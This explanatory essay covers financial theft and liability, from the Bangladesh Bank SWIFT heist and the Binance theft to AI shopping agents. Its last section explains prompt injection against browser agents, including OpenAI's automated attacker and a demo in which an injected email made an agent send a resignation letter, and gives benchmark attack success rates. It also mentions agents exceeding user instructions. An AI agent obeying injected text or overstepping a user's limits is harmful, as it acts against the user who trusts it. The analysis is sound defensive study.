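The thieves had timed the theft for days when the banks would be closed. Friday is part of the weekend in Bangladesh, the New York Fed was closed on Saturday and Sunday, and Monday was the Lunar New Year holiday in the Philippines. Malware had also stopped the printer that normally produced a paper record of Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT messages, which staff took for an ordinary fault. Before the Manila branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) opened on Tuesday, Bangladesh Bank had asked RCBC to stop the payments, but most of the money left the accounts that day anyway. Much of it went to casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law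 did not yet cover.

### Why nobody could simply reverse the payments

A chargeback can reverse a card payment, but a large bank transfer cannot be undone once it settles, a principle called settlement finality. The *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, international standards published in 2012 by committees of central banks and securities regulators, describes final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer".

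Suppose Bank A pays Bank B $50 million at noon, and Bank B uses it at one o'clock to pay Bank C. If Bank A could take its money back at five, Bank B would be $50 million short and might fail, which would hurt banks that had never dealt with Bank A. Making payments final lets a bank use the money it receives without worrying about whether the payment was genuine. This makes theft harder to undo, but it prevents losses from one bad payment from spreading through the banking system.

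The thief does not legally own the money even after the transfer is final, so the victim can still ask the receiving bank to freeze it, or go to court. This works best while the money is still in an account. The $20 million sent to Sri Lanka came back because the banks handling it grew suspicious before the recipient could spend it. The sum was unusually large, and the thieves had misspelled "foundation" in the recipient's name as "fandation". In Manila, the money had been turned into cash and casino chips. A casino operator eventually handed over about $15 million, and Bangladesh Bank sued RCBC in New York in 2019 to try to recover the rest.

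### Mandatory controls after the theft

The thieves had taken over a SWIFT customer's computers, and SWIFT found no breach of its own network. Other thieves had done the same in January 2015, when they stole about $12 million from Banco del Austro in Ecuador. Banks act on SWIFT messages because they trust the sender's security, so one badly protected bank puts all of them at risk.

SWIFT responded by launching its Customer Security Programme in 2016. The first version of the programme's rules, published in 2017, had 16 mandatory controls and 11 advisory ones, and SWIFT has since made several of the advisory ones mandatory. Customers must separate their SWIFT computers from the rest of their network, require more than a password to log in, install security updates promptly and check that nobody has tampered with the software.

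Each customer must declare every year whether it complies. SWIFT can report those that don't to their supervisors, and a bank can ask to see another bank's declaration before deciding how far to trust its messages. Customers at first assessed themselves, but since 2021 they have needed an independent assessment, which their own internal auditors may carry out.

SWIFT's mandatory controls are stricter than the chip-card liability shift, which let a shop keep its old terminal and pay for the fraud. A bank on the SWIFT network cannot skip them and pay for any thefts instead.

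In 2018 the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a group of central banks, published a strategy for reducing fraud in wholesale payments, the large transfers that banks make to one another. The committee asks payment systems to set security requirements for everyone who connects to them, give members tools to spot unusual payments, and agree in advance how to respond to a suspected fraud. Settled payments remain final under the strategy, but a faster response can stop a payment before it settles or freeze the money where it arrives.

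Such thefts are too rare to give a meaningful rate, so it is hard to tell how much these measures have helped. Thieves still stole about $10 million from Banco de Chile in May 2018. Security rules aimed at outsiders also do little against dishonest staff. That year, Punjab National Bank in India disclosed that employees had used SWIFT to send unauthorised guarantees worth about $1.8 billion.

### Reserves for the largest failures

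Stronger security makes a disaster less likely but does not cover the losses if one happens. The *Principles* deal with one kind of disaster, in which a large member of a payment or trading system cannot pay what it owes. They apply to systemically important payment systems, systems that record and settle securities trades, and central counterparties. A central counterparty, or clearing house, stands between the buyer and seller in each trade and pays one side if the other defaults.

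The required reserves depend on the type of system:

| System | Minimum resources against members' credit losses |
|---|---|
| Central counterparty that clears complex products or is systemically important in several countries | Enough for the failure of the two members, with their affiliates, that would cause the largest combined loss in "extreme but plausible" markets |
| Other central counterparties | The same test for the one largest member and its affiliates |
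| Payment and securities settlement systems | Enough to cover the exposure to each member fully, with a high degree of confidence |
| Systems that settle only net balances and do not guarantee them, where members are exposed to one another | Enough for the two members, with their affiliates, that would create the largest combined exposure |

A central counterparty holds these reserves in addition to the collateral that members post, which must cover at least 99 percent of the estimated range of future losses on their positions. A separate rule requires enough cash or similar resources to keep making payments on time if the member with the largest obligations fails.

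An invented clearing house shows how far this is from budgeting for average losses. It has 20 members, each with a 0.5 percent chance of failing in a year. In a severe market, the failure of the largest would cost $600 million more than its collateral, the second largest $400 million, and each of the other 18 $100 million. Even if every failure happened in such a market, the expected loss would be

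0.005 × ($600 million + $400 million + 18 × $100 million) = $14 million a year.

A shop would set aside $14 million, while a clearing house that must cover its two largest members needs $1 billion, about 71 times as much.

A single default can use up much of such a reserve. In September 2018 a Norwegian electricity trader could not cover his losses at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm. They exceeded his collateral by €114 million, and €107 million of that came from a fund of about €166 million that the other members had contributed to and then had to refill. If losses exceed all of a clearing house's resources, the remaining options include government support.

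These reserves are for members that fail, and the *Principles* treat a cyberattack mainly as an operational risk. The *Principles* require systems to plan to restart critical computers within two hours of a disruption and finish settlement by the end of the day. They also require an operator to hold liquid assets worth at least six months of its running costs. These assets would keep the operator in business for a while, but they are not meant to cover a very large theft.

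### $6.3 billion from Binance

The largest theft yet was on 29 October 2026, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. That is 19 percent of the $33.41 billion lost to card fraud worldwide in 2024, and equal to the losses from 81 million average frauds on American debit cards.

AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives Binance's account of the attack. In June, an employee who worked on the company's wallets, the systems that hold and transfer its crypto, downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, another engineer ran malicious code after a job interview with a company that did not exist. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools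 to take control of two wallet developers' machines.

Nine days later they emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other coins. Binance suspended customer withdrawals, but this did not stop the thieves, whose last transfer came nearly four hours after their first.

The FBI blames a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, and North Korea rejects the accusation. Binance also said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. The one attack that succeeded cost $6.3 billion, so stopping 57 out of 58 was not the excellent result it would be for a shop.

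Past losses would have been a poor guide to how much Binance needed to set aside. According to figures from the research firm Chainalysis, cited in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), the average loss per North Korean crypto hack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. Suspected North Korean hacks took more than $13 billion over those six years, and the Binance theft appears to account for nearly half of that total.

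### Who paid, and what came back

Binance bore the loss and repaid its customers. By 2 November it had used its corporate treasury and its emergency and insurance funds to replace about 95 percent of the stolen crypto, according to The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026). Kommersant's *Binance возместила своим клиентам похищенные хакерами $6,3 млрд* (2026) reports that it had covered the full amount from its own reserves by 12 November. Withdrawals resumed in stages from 1 November, and Binance announced the end of the freeze on 27 November, according to Cabral's *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (2026).

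The "recovery" in that headline does not mean getting the stolen coins back. Bitcoin has no operator that can cancel a payment, though stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, usually have an issuer that can freeze them. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) reports that Tether, Circle and the exchange Coinbase froze around $2.5 billion of stolen stablecoins. Roberts considers the other coins gone for good and estimates Binance's net loss at $3.8 billion. The thieves converted most of what they could into ether, another cryptocurrency, and some trading platforms said they had no way to block them.

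Returning stolen money takes time even after it has been frozen. Stone (2026), in *Binance Hack Money*, reported in mid-November that American authorities had court approval to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the $2.7 billion then frozen, but had not yet returned any money. On 23 November the US government announced action to forfeit more than $1.1 billion (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026).

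Binance survived mainly because it is large and profitable. Its emergency fund for users had a target of about $1 billion, less than a sixth of the loss. In early November, Stone (2026) reported in *Binance SAFU Fund Is Half Spent After the Hack* that Binance had spent about half the fund and given no date for refilling it. Binance also drew on reserves meant to steady its derivatives business.

Binance held $171 billion of customers' assets just before the theft, so the thieves took under 4 percent of them. The next-largest exchange, OKX, holds about $29 billion. A theft of the same size there would have taken 22 percent, and OKX's customers might well have lost money.

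### How much AI mattered

Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, blamed AI in an interview quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026), saying it is "making hacking so much easier now". But Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the stolen credentials were all familiar methods that needed no AI model. He thought the only new element was that the victim's own AI tool helped the attackers.

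Both men have an interest in the answer. A founder may prefer to blame a powerful new technology rather than ordinary security mistakes, and Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls. But Segal's account fits the published facts better. Binance has described one step that involved AI, and it has not explained exactly what the tool did or whether the hackers could have succeeded without it.

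The speed of the theft is weak evidence that the thieves used AI, because an ordinary script can also empty a wallet in minutes. Roberts found no sign that AI agents had carried out the attack, but thought its pace suggested the hackers were using AI to improve their methods. The thieves later passed the money through about 12,000 wallets, and Tom Robinson, co-founder of the crypto-tracing firm Elliptic, thought this was probably conventional automation under human supervision. The thieves may still have used AI to research their targets or make the fake employer more convincing, which would leave few traces on Binance's systems.

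### Where pricing stops

Payment firms budget for fraud when each loss is small and somebody can reverse or refund it. They need a different approach when a single loss is hard to reverse and large compared with the capital of whoever has to pay. Bangladesh Bank had about $28 billion of foreign reserves in 2016, so it could have survived losing the full $951 million that thieves tried to steal, but the same loss would have bankrupted many commercial banks.

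The shop's rule was to minimise total expected cost. An institution that could be ruined by one event needs a further condition,

*L* ≤ *K*,

where *L* is the most that a single event can cost it and *K* is the capital it has available to pay. Security controls make the event less likely. Limits reduce *L*, and reserves increase *K*.

Leaving the choice to the institution can go badly wrong. Suppose an exchange has $1 billion of capital and keeps $3 billion of customers' coins in internet-connected wallets. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that thieves take everything in those wallets. The exchange could keep only $500 million online and move the rest to offline storage for $15 million a year. This would cut the expected loss from $30 million a year to $5 million, so it is worth the cost.

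In a $3 billion theft, the owners would lose only their $1 billion, and the customers would lose the other $2 billion. The limit would therefore cut the owners' expected loss from $10 million a year to $5 million, so they would not spend $15 million on it. Making the exchange liable for the whole theft would not change this, because it cannot pay more than it has. A regulator would have to require the exchange to adopt the limit or hold more capital.

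The same calculation applies to a company that lets AI agents make payments. It needs a limit on each order and another on the total that all its agents can spend in an hour or a day. The second limit must be low enough that the company could afford to lose the whole amount.

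## Who pays when an AI shopping agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose a user gives a shopping agent her card and asks it to buy the best laptop under $500 for her 13-year-old, and the agent buys one for $900. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, uses this request as an example of what shopping agents do. Who pays for the mistake depends on why it happened, how the agent paid, and what record exists of the request.

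### Three causes of the same charge

A thief may have stolen the user's card details and ordered the laptop for himself, without involving her real shopping agent. He could have taken the details from a shop's database, or from a fake shopping agent that he persuaded her to install.

An attacker may instead have used prompt injection to make her real agent order the $900 laptop from the attacker's own shop.

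An agent may misread the request, rely on an old price, or treat a $500 limit as a preference. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of a user who asks for five apples and receives five pounds of them. In another example, a user asks for "the new Nikes" and the agent pays $10,000 for a counterfeit pair.

The bank sees a $900 charge from an electronics shop in all three cases. Distance from the customer's home, one of the bank's usual clues to fraud, is less useful because an agent may run in a distant data centre.

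An agent may also buy the wrong thing because its developer designed it to favour shops that pay the developer a commission. A human agent with such a conflict of interest would normally have to disclose it and get the customer's consent. Lawyers disagree about whether the same duty applies to software, because the standard American definition of an agent assumes a person.

### Debit cards and Regulation E

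Regulation E limits a debit-card customer's losses only if the payment was unauthorised. A payment generally counts as authorised if the customer gave her card or login to the person who made it, even if that person went beyond her instructions. It counts as unauthorised if she had already told the bank that the person could no longer make payments, or if the person obtained the card or login from her by fraud or robbery.

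The user with the fake shopping agent therefore keeps her protection, while the user whose real agent misread her request probably owes the full $900. If the second user tells the bank to stop accepting her agent's payments and the agent buys another laptop the next day, she should not have to pay for that laptop.

*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the American law firm Goodwin, calls this "largely settled" for human and AI delegates alike. The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain. It asks whether letting an agent use an account counts as handing over the card, and what happens if an attacker has compromised the agent. A court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received the card. Users are safer planning around Goodwin's reading, especially as the card networks' "zero liability" promises also cover only unauthorised purchases.

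### Credit cards and Regulation Z

Under Regulation Z, a credit-card purchase is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the user expressly allowed. Implied authority covers whatever the task reasonably requires, and apparent authority is what the shop could reasonably infer from the user's own conduct.

The user had set a $500 limit, so the agent had no actual authority to spend $900. But she gave it a working card and the shop could not see the limit, so the agent arguably had apparent authority. A cardholder who lends a card to a relative is in much the same position when the relative overspends.

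Credit cards give her another way to contest the charge. She can dispute a purchase if she did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. Her claim would be strong if the shop had advertised the laptop at $480 and charged $900, but it is much weaker if the shop advertised it at $900 and sent what the agent ordered. Goodwin warns that users who merely dislike an agent's choice have a reason to describe it as a delivery problem, and that the merchant bears the loss in practice if the dispute succeeds.

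| Cause of the $900 charge | Who pays on a debit card | Who pays on a credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses stolen card details | Bank or shop, apart from the user's capped share | Issuer or shop, apart from $50 at most |
| An attacker hijacks the agent | Unsettled, but the bank can argue that the user gave the agent access | Unsettled, and likely to depend on apparent authority |
| The agent misreads the request | Probably the user | Probably the user, unless she wins a dispute and the shop pays |

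Wire transfers and commercial payment orders follow state law instead. If a bank and its customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer is generally liable for the payment even if nobody authorised it. A small firm whose agent pays a false invoice by wire therefore has less protection than a consumer.

### Claims against the company that runs the agent

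Neither regulation settles whether the user can recover the $900 from the AI company. Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

A price limit is easy to judge, but users leave many conditions unstated. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a flight that meets every instruction but leaves only one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The user didn't specify a longer connection because she assumed the ticket would be usable.

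Even a user with a good case may not find it worth pursuing. Participants at a 2025 symposium held by the Consumer Bankers Association doubted that many people would bring small claims against AI companies, citing legal costs and arbitration clauses, which stop customers from suing as a group. Unless an AI company pays voluntarily, most losses of a few hundred dollars will probably stay with the user or the shop.

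### The same purchase in Britain

Under British law, who pays depends mainly on whether the customer consented to the payment in the way she had agreed with her payment provider, usually by entering a PIN or using a fingerprint. According to Coyle, in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, it makes no difference that an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket. A customer who approves an expensive laptop with her fingerprint ordinarily has to pay for it.

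If the law required that check and the provider skipped it, the provider generally has to refund her. But she may lose this protection if she gives an agent free use of her card and PIN, since decisions by Britain's financial ombudsman suggest that payments made this way can count as authorised.

The type of card also matters, because credit-card issuers commonly suspend or reverse a disputed charge while they investigate, whereas a debit-card user has already lost the money and must try to get it back. Coyle warns that Britain's scam refunds may not cover a customer whose agent was deceived.

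A British user could complain that the AI company performed its service badly, but the usual remedies are a repeat of the service or a lower price. Neither helps much if she cannot return the laptop. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, makes companies strictly liable for harm caused by defective software. It excludes purely financial losses, so it would not cover the loss if an agent overspent by $400.

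### Registration, limited tokens and signed requests

Card networks and technology companies want to establish before a purchase which agent may pay and what the user asked for. Their systems differ, but a purchase can work like this:

1. The AI company registers its agent with the card network. Visa requires companies that offer such payments to register, according to Goodwin. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent also signs its requests to a shop's website, so the shop can distinguish it from other automated visitors.

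2. The user links her card to the agent. The agent receives a payment token, a substitute card number that can be restricted to one agent and a maximum amount. A thief who copies the token cannot use it freely elsewhere.

3. The user approves a record of her request, such as "one laptop, at most $500, by Friday". Her device adds a digital signature. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) calls these records mandates, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent serves a similar purpose.

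4. The agent chooses a laptop and sends the signed record with the payment request, possibly with details of the basket.

5. The network or issuer compares the request with the purchase. If the laptop costs $900, it can refuse the payment.

The user's device calculates the signature from a secret key and the text of the request, much as a chip card calculates its payment codes, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an attacker changes "$500" to "$900", the signature no longer matches the text.

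A signed record of the user's limits deals well with the $900 laptop, because a computer can compare the price with the limit. It helps less when a hijacked agent buys a worthless laptop from a fake shop for $499, which satisfies every recorded limit. The record can also be wrong from the start. If the agent records the limit as "$900" and the user approves it without looking, the record becomes evidence against her. Under both American regulations, the bank has to prove that a payment was authorised, and her signature makes that easier.

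A more detailed record would prevent more disputes but take longer to approve. Similarly, Goodwin says that asking users to read a shop's terms before each purchase would reduce risk but make the agent less appealing. It suggests asking for confirmation when the amount or the merchant is unusual.

As with manual reviews of orders, asking the user to confirm a purchase is worthwhile when it costs less than the loss it prevents on average. Suppose an agent gets 2 percent of purchases wrong, the user always spots a mistake when asked, and each interruption takes 50 cents' worth of her time. If a wrong laptop would cost her $160 in return fees and postage, asking saves her $3.20 on average. For a phone cable that would cost $5 to replace, asking saves only 10 cents on average, which is less than the interruption costs.

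Many people may welcome an agent asking them before it makes a large purchase. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that 52 percent of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent is at the checkout with a $300 purchase.

These safeguards also cost shops money. Stripe lets agents pay with a single-use virtual card, but merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept. There are also several competing standards. Stripe and OpenAI launched their own protocol soon after Google launched AP2, according to Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*.

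### American Express's promise to pay

In April 2026 American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which promised to protect customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The promise goes well beyond what Regulations E and Z require, and American Express called it the first of its kind in the industry.

American Express's *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions. The customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express. The AI company must have registered the agent and connected it to American Express's software, and the agent must have sent American Express a purchase request that the customer had authenticated. The purchase must differ from that request, and the customer must first try to return the goods if possible.

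The cover includes the full price and other reasonable costs that result directly from the error. Suppose the shop takes back the $900 laptop but keeps a 15 percent restocking fee, and the user pays $25 for postage. She gets $765 back, which leaves her $160 short. American Express should pay that $160 if it considers the costs reasonable. If the shop refuses the return, the claim could be for the full $900.

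American Express may refuse a claim if it cannot verify what the customer wanted, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples of wording that is hard to verify. The user who asked for the best laptop under $500 could show that $900 was over her limit, but if the agent had bought a slow laptop for $450, she would struggle to prove that it was not the best.

A token limited to $500 would already have stopped the $900 purchase. The cover would therefore be most useful for errors that a spending limit misses but a record can prove, such as buying a $480 laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory when the user specified 16.

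It is unclear whether Agent Purchase Protection has started. In April, American Express said it would offer the cover "in the future" and publish the full terms and a list of registered agents later. The first service built on its agent software, OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched for American Express cards in November 2026 and became available to more subscribers in December. Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, reports that purchases made through the wallet carry the card's usual benefits and protections, but does not mention Agent Purchase Protection.

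The cover may also apply to few errors, because ChatGPT Wallet users check the final basket and confirm every purchase before the agent goes to checkout. If a user confirms a basket showing a $900 laptop, American Express could reasonably argue that she approved it. Confirmation should prevent many errors, but it also shifts responsibility for the rest back to the user.

### Banks keep agents out

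Several large American banks responded to the uncertainty in late 2026 by restricting agents. On 13 October Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the bank's executives also said customers could be liable if an agent using their login did something they did not want. By late November, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) described this as a warning from major banks generally.

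*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital banking platforms. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments the agents authorise, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

If the agent pays the shop by card, whether it can buy the $900 laptop at all might depend on which bank issued the card. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in November that JPMorgan was blocking purchases by agents whose users had given them a card number. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citi.

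The banks have some reason for concern. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, citing unnamed people, that banks have found agents in customers' accounts and that some of the agents seemed to be exceeding their instructions. One executive said it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent. But Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

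Banks also have a commercial reason to prefer a ban on agents to a liability rule that would let them in, whether or not their security concerns are valid. An agent could move a customer's idle money to an account that pays more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and Albu cites an estimate that paying 3 percent on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year.

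### What merchants, officials and AI companies want

Merchants fear they will pay for mistakes made by other companies' software. The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 the year of the AI agent buying spree* claims that wrong sizes, misunderstood preferences and buyers who change their minds are putting chargebacks "on steroids". But American Express believes its system will reduce disputes because everyone will have a better record of what the customer wanted. Both have an interest in the answer and made their predictions early. Kubinec (2026), in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*, still described the use of shopping agents as relatively limited in April 2026.

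Goodwin notes that large merchants can use contracts to make the agent's provider bear this risk, but smaller shops may not have the bargaining power. If a customer successfully disputes the charge for the $900 laptop, a national chain might recover the money from the AI company, while an independent shop might have to take the loss itself.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York told a banking conference in November that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. Under that proposal, the provider of the laptop agent would be liable and the shop would keep its money. OpenAI could respond to such a claim that ChatGPT Wallet users approve every purchase.

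New federal rules do not seem close. The Consumer Bankers Association thought immediate changes were unlikely and suggested private network rules that would also bind AI developers. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies had left agents out of their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to address them. According to Albu, regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable.

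### Making the AI company pay

When a shopping agent misreads a request and no fraud is involved, the AI company can usually prevent the mistake most easily. It can improve the model, compare each basket with the request and decide when the agent should ask the user for confirmation. The shop sees only an order, and the user may not learn of the purchase until afterwards.

Suppose a company's agents make one million purchases a year, 1 percent of them are wrong, and each mistake costs $60 after returns, for a total loss of $600,000. A new check would cost the company $200,000 and prevent half the mistakes, saving $300,000. The company comes out $100,000 ahead if it bears the losses, but if users and shops bear them, its only gain is any improvement in its reputation.

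American Express's promise gives developers a weaker incentive to prevent errors because American Express pays for them. The company could still charge the developers of error-prone agents or refuse to register those agents, much as Visa puts pressure on acquirers whose merchants have too much fraud.

If AI companies always pay for wrong purchases, users could change their minds and blame the agent, and they might give less careful instructions. One compromise would be for the AI company to pay when a purchase breaks a limit in the signed record, and for the user to pay when it only goes against a wish they never stated. The company would then have a reason to keep those records vague, so card networks might need to require a few details, such as the maximum price, the quantity and whether the user can return the goods.

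Small mistakes like these resemble card fraud in that most cost little, money can repair them, and they could become frequent enough to measure. They are less independent than card frauds, because one faulty model update could make thousands of agents misread similar requests. In the invented example, an update that raised the error rate from 1 to 5 percent for a week would add about 770 mistakes and $46,000 in losses, which a company of that size could probably afford.

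Setting a tolerable error rate would require better records than ordinary dispute figures. Those figures miss users who return a mistaken purchase, such as the $900 laptop, without disputing the charge, and they may count users who simply regret a purchase as victims of an agent's error. Card networks would need to mark purchases made by agents and separate cases of theft, hijacking and misreading. If the true error rate were 1 percent, a sample of 10,000 purchases would contain about 100 mistakes, enough to notice if a new version of the agent doubled the rate.

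## Browser agents that can be hijacked by web pages

A spending limit would not stop a hijacked shopping agent from buying a worthless $499 laptop from a fake shop. A browser agent can also read its user's email, fill in forms, send messages and delete files. Any page it opens may contain a prompt injection, text that the agent mistakes for its user's instructions. AI companies publish how often such attacks succeed in tests, and the success rates have fallen greatly since 2025. But a 1 percent success rate in one of these tests does not measure the same thing as a 1 percent card fraud rate.

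### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Training can make the model more likely to follow the user than the web page, but nothing in this process separates commands from information.

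Suppose a user asks an agent to compare printer prices, and a product review on one page contains an instruction to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger. A human shopper would see at once that the reviewer has no authority to ask for this. A well-trained agent will usually ignore the instruction too, but only because training has made the agent unlikely to obey.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, contrasts prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into an ordinary form field, such as the one for a surname, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own command and the contents of the field to the database separately,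 so that the database treats whatever was typed as a surname.

Language models have no equivalent fix. Developers can mark outside text as data and train models to give it less weight, but David C thinks these methods may never stop the attacks completely. Blocking known phrases is weaker, because attackers can keep rewording their instructions.

David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". An attacker who cannot open the user's inbox can get the agent, which has access, to open it for him. Security teams should therefore treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

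### The comparison with scams

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection with online scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Atlas is OpenAI's browser, whose agent can click and type for the user. Both OpenAI and David C expect to manage the problem rather than end it, though OpenAI does not use the term "residual risk" and David C does not make the comparison with scams.

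Hijacking browser agents resembles payment fraud in that attackers adapt, and defenders can make success rarer and harder but not impossible. But all users of an agent depend on the same model, so an attacker can practise on their own copy and then use whatever works against other people's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model gives the example of a malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could hijack every agent that summarises it.

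Sharing one model also helps defenders. An AI company can retrain its model and send the new version to everyone, whereas a bank cannot quickly teach millions of customers to recognise a new scam.

In December 2025, OpenAI gave all Atlas users an improved version of its browser agent, trained against new attacks. To find these attacks, OpenAI had trained a second language model to write them, rewarding it when they succeeded. This attacking model could try a draft in a simulator, see how the agent would respond and revise the draft. It could also see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. In one demonstration, it wrote an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter.

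OpenAI called the early results promising but did not say how many real attacks the work had prevented. The resignation letter also shows why a refund may not repair the harm. The user could explain the mistake to the chief executive, but the chief executive would already have read the letter.

### What the tests measure

The most detailed recent results come from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI testing bodies and several AI companies. People wrote prompt injections against leading models in public competitions. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,804 that worked well across different models. It used them in 37 scenarios where a successful attack would cause irreversible harm, such as leaked data, deleted files or an unintended payment.

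Anthropic published these results in September 2026, two months before it released Fable 5.2. They give the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53 percent. Fable 5.1 did worst when it operated a computer through its screen, as a browser agent does. Its rate there was 4.1 percent after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3 percent for coding.

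Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their safeguards against prompt injection, so the finished products may do better. It did leave Anthropic's general misuse filters on, and these redirected 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. It tested the other companies' models as released to the public, with any safeguards included.

Nobody wrote these attacks specifically for Fable 5.1, which is a more important limitation. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the competitions because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. A real attacker would also tailor the attack, so someone who has studied the model may succeed more often than the published rates.

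The measured rate depends heavily on which attacks are used. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. In September, after Gray Swan added new attacks and scenarios, the same model's rate was 4.8 percent.

OpenAI's figures come from different tests, so they do not show whose model is safer. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks but 97.13 percent of indirect ones, which arrive through outside content such as web pages. About one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. OpenAI says its larger GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

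Tests of browser agents show both the progress and the value of safeguards around the model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of figures that Anthropic published in April 2026, gives these success rates:

| Model in a browser | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0% |

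The safeguards stopped about nine in ten attacks that would otherwise have worked against Opus 4.6. The Decoder later reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is an excellent result, but the sample is small. Even if the true success rate for attacks were 2 percent, there would be about a 7 percent chance of seeing none succeed in 129 scenarios.

Newer models are not always safer. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula conclude in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 and its safeguards have become less effective at blocking prompt injection. A company that based its spending limits on one model's results would need to recheck those limits after every update.

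### Why an attack success rate is not a fraud rate

A card fraud rate counts losses across all payments, nearly all of them honest. An attack success rate counts only the occasions when somebody attacks. Let *a* be the share of an agent's tasks in which it meets an attack, *s* the attack success rate and *L* the average loss from a successful attack. The expected loss per task is

*a* · *s* · *L*.

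The tests measure only *s*, the share of attacks that succeed, but losses also depend on how often agents encounter attacks. Suppose a company's agents make one million purchases a year, worth $100 million in total, with *s* at 1 percent and *L*, the loss per successful attack, at $500. If agents encounter an attack in one purchase out of 10,000, there are 100 attacks, one succeeds, and the loss is $500, or 0.05 basis points of sales. If they encounter one in every 100 purchases, 100 attacks succeed and the loss is $50,000, or 5 basis points, which is close to the worldwide rate of card fraud.

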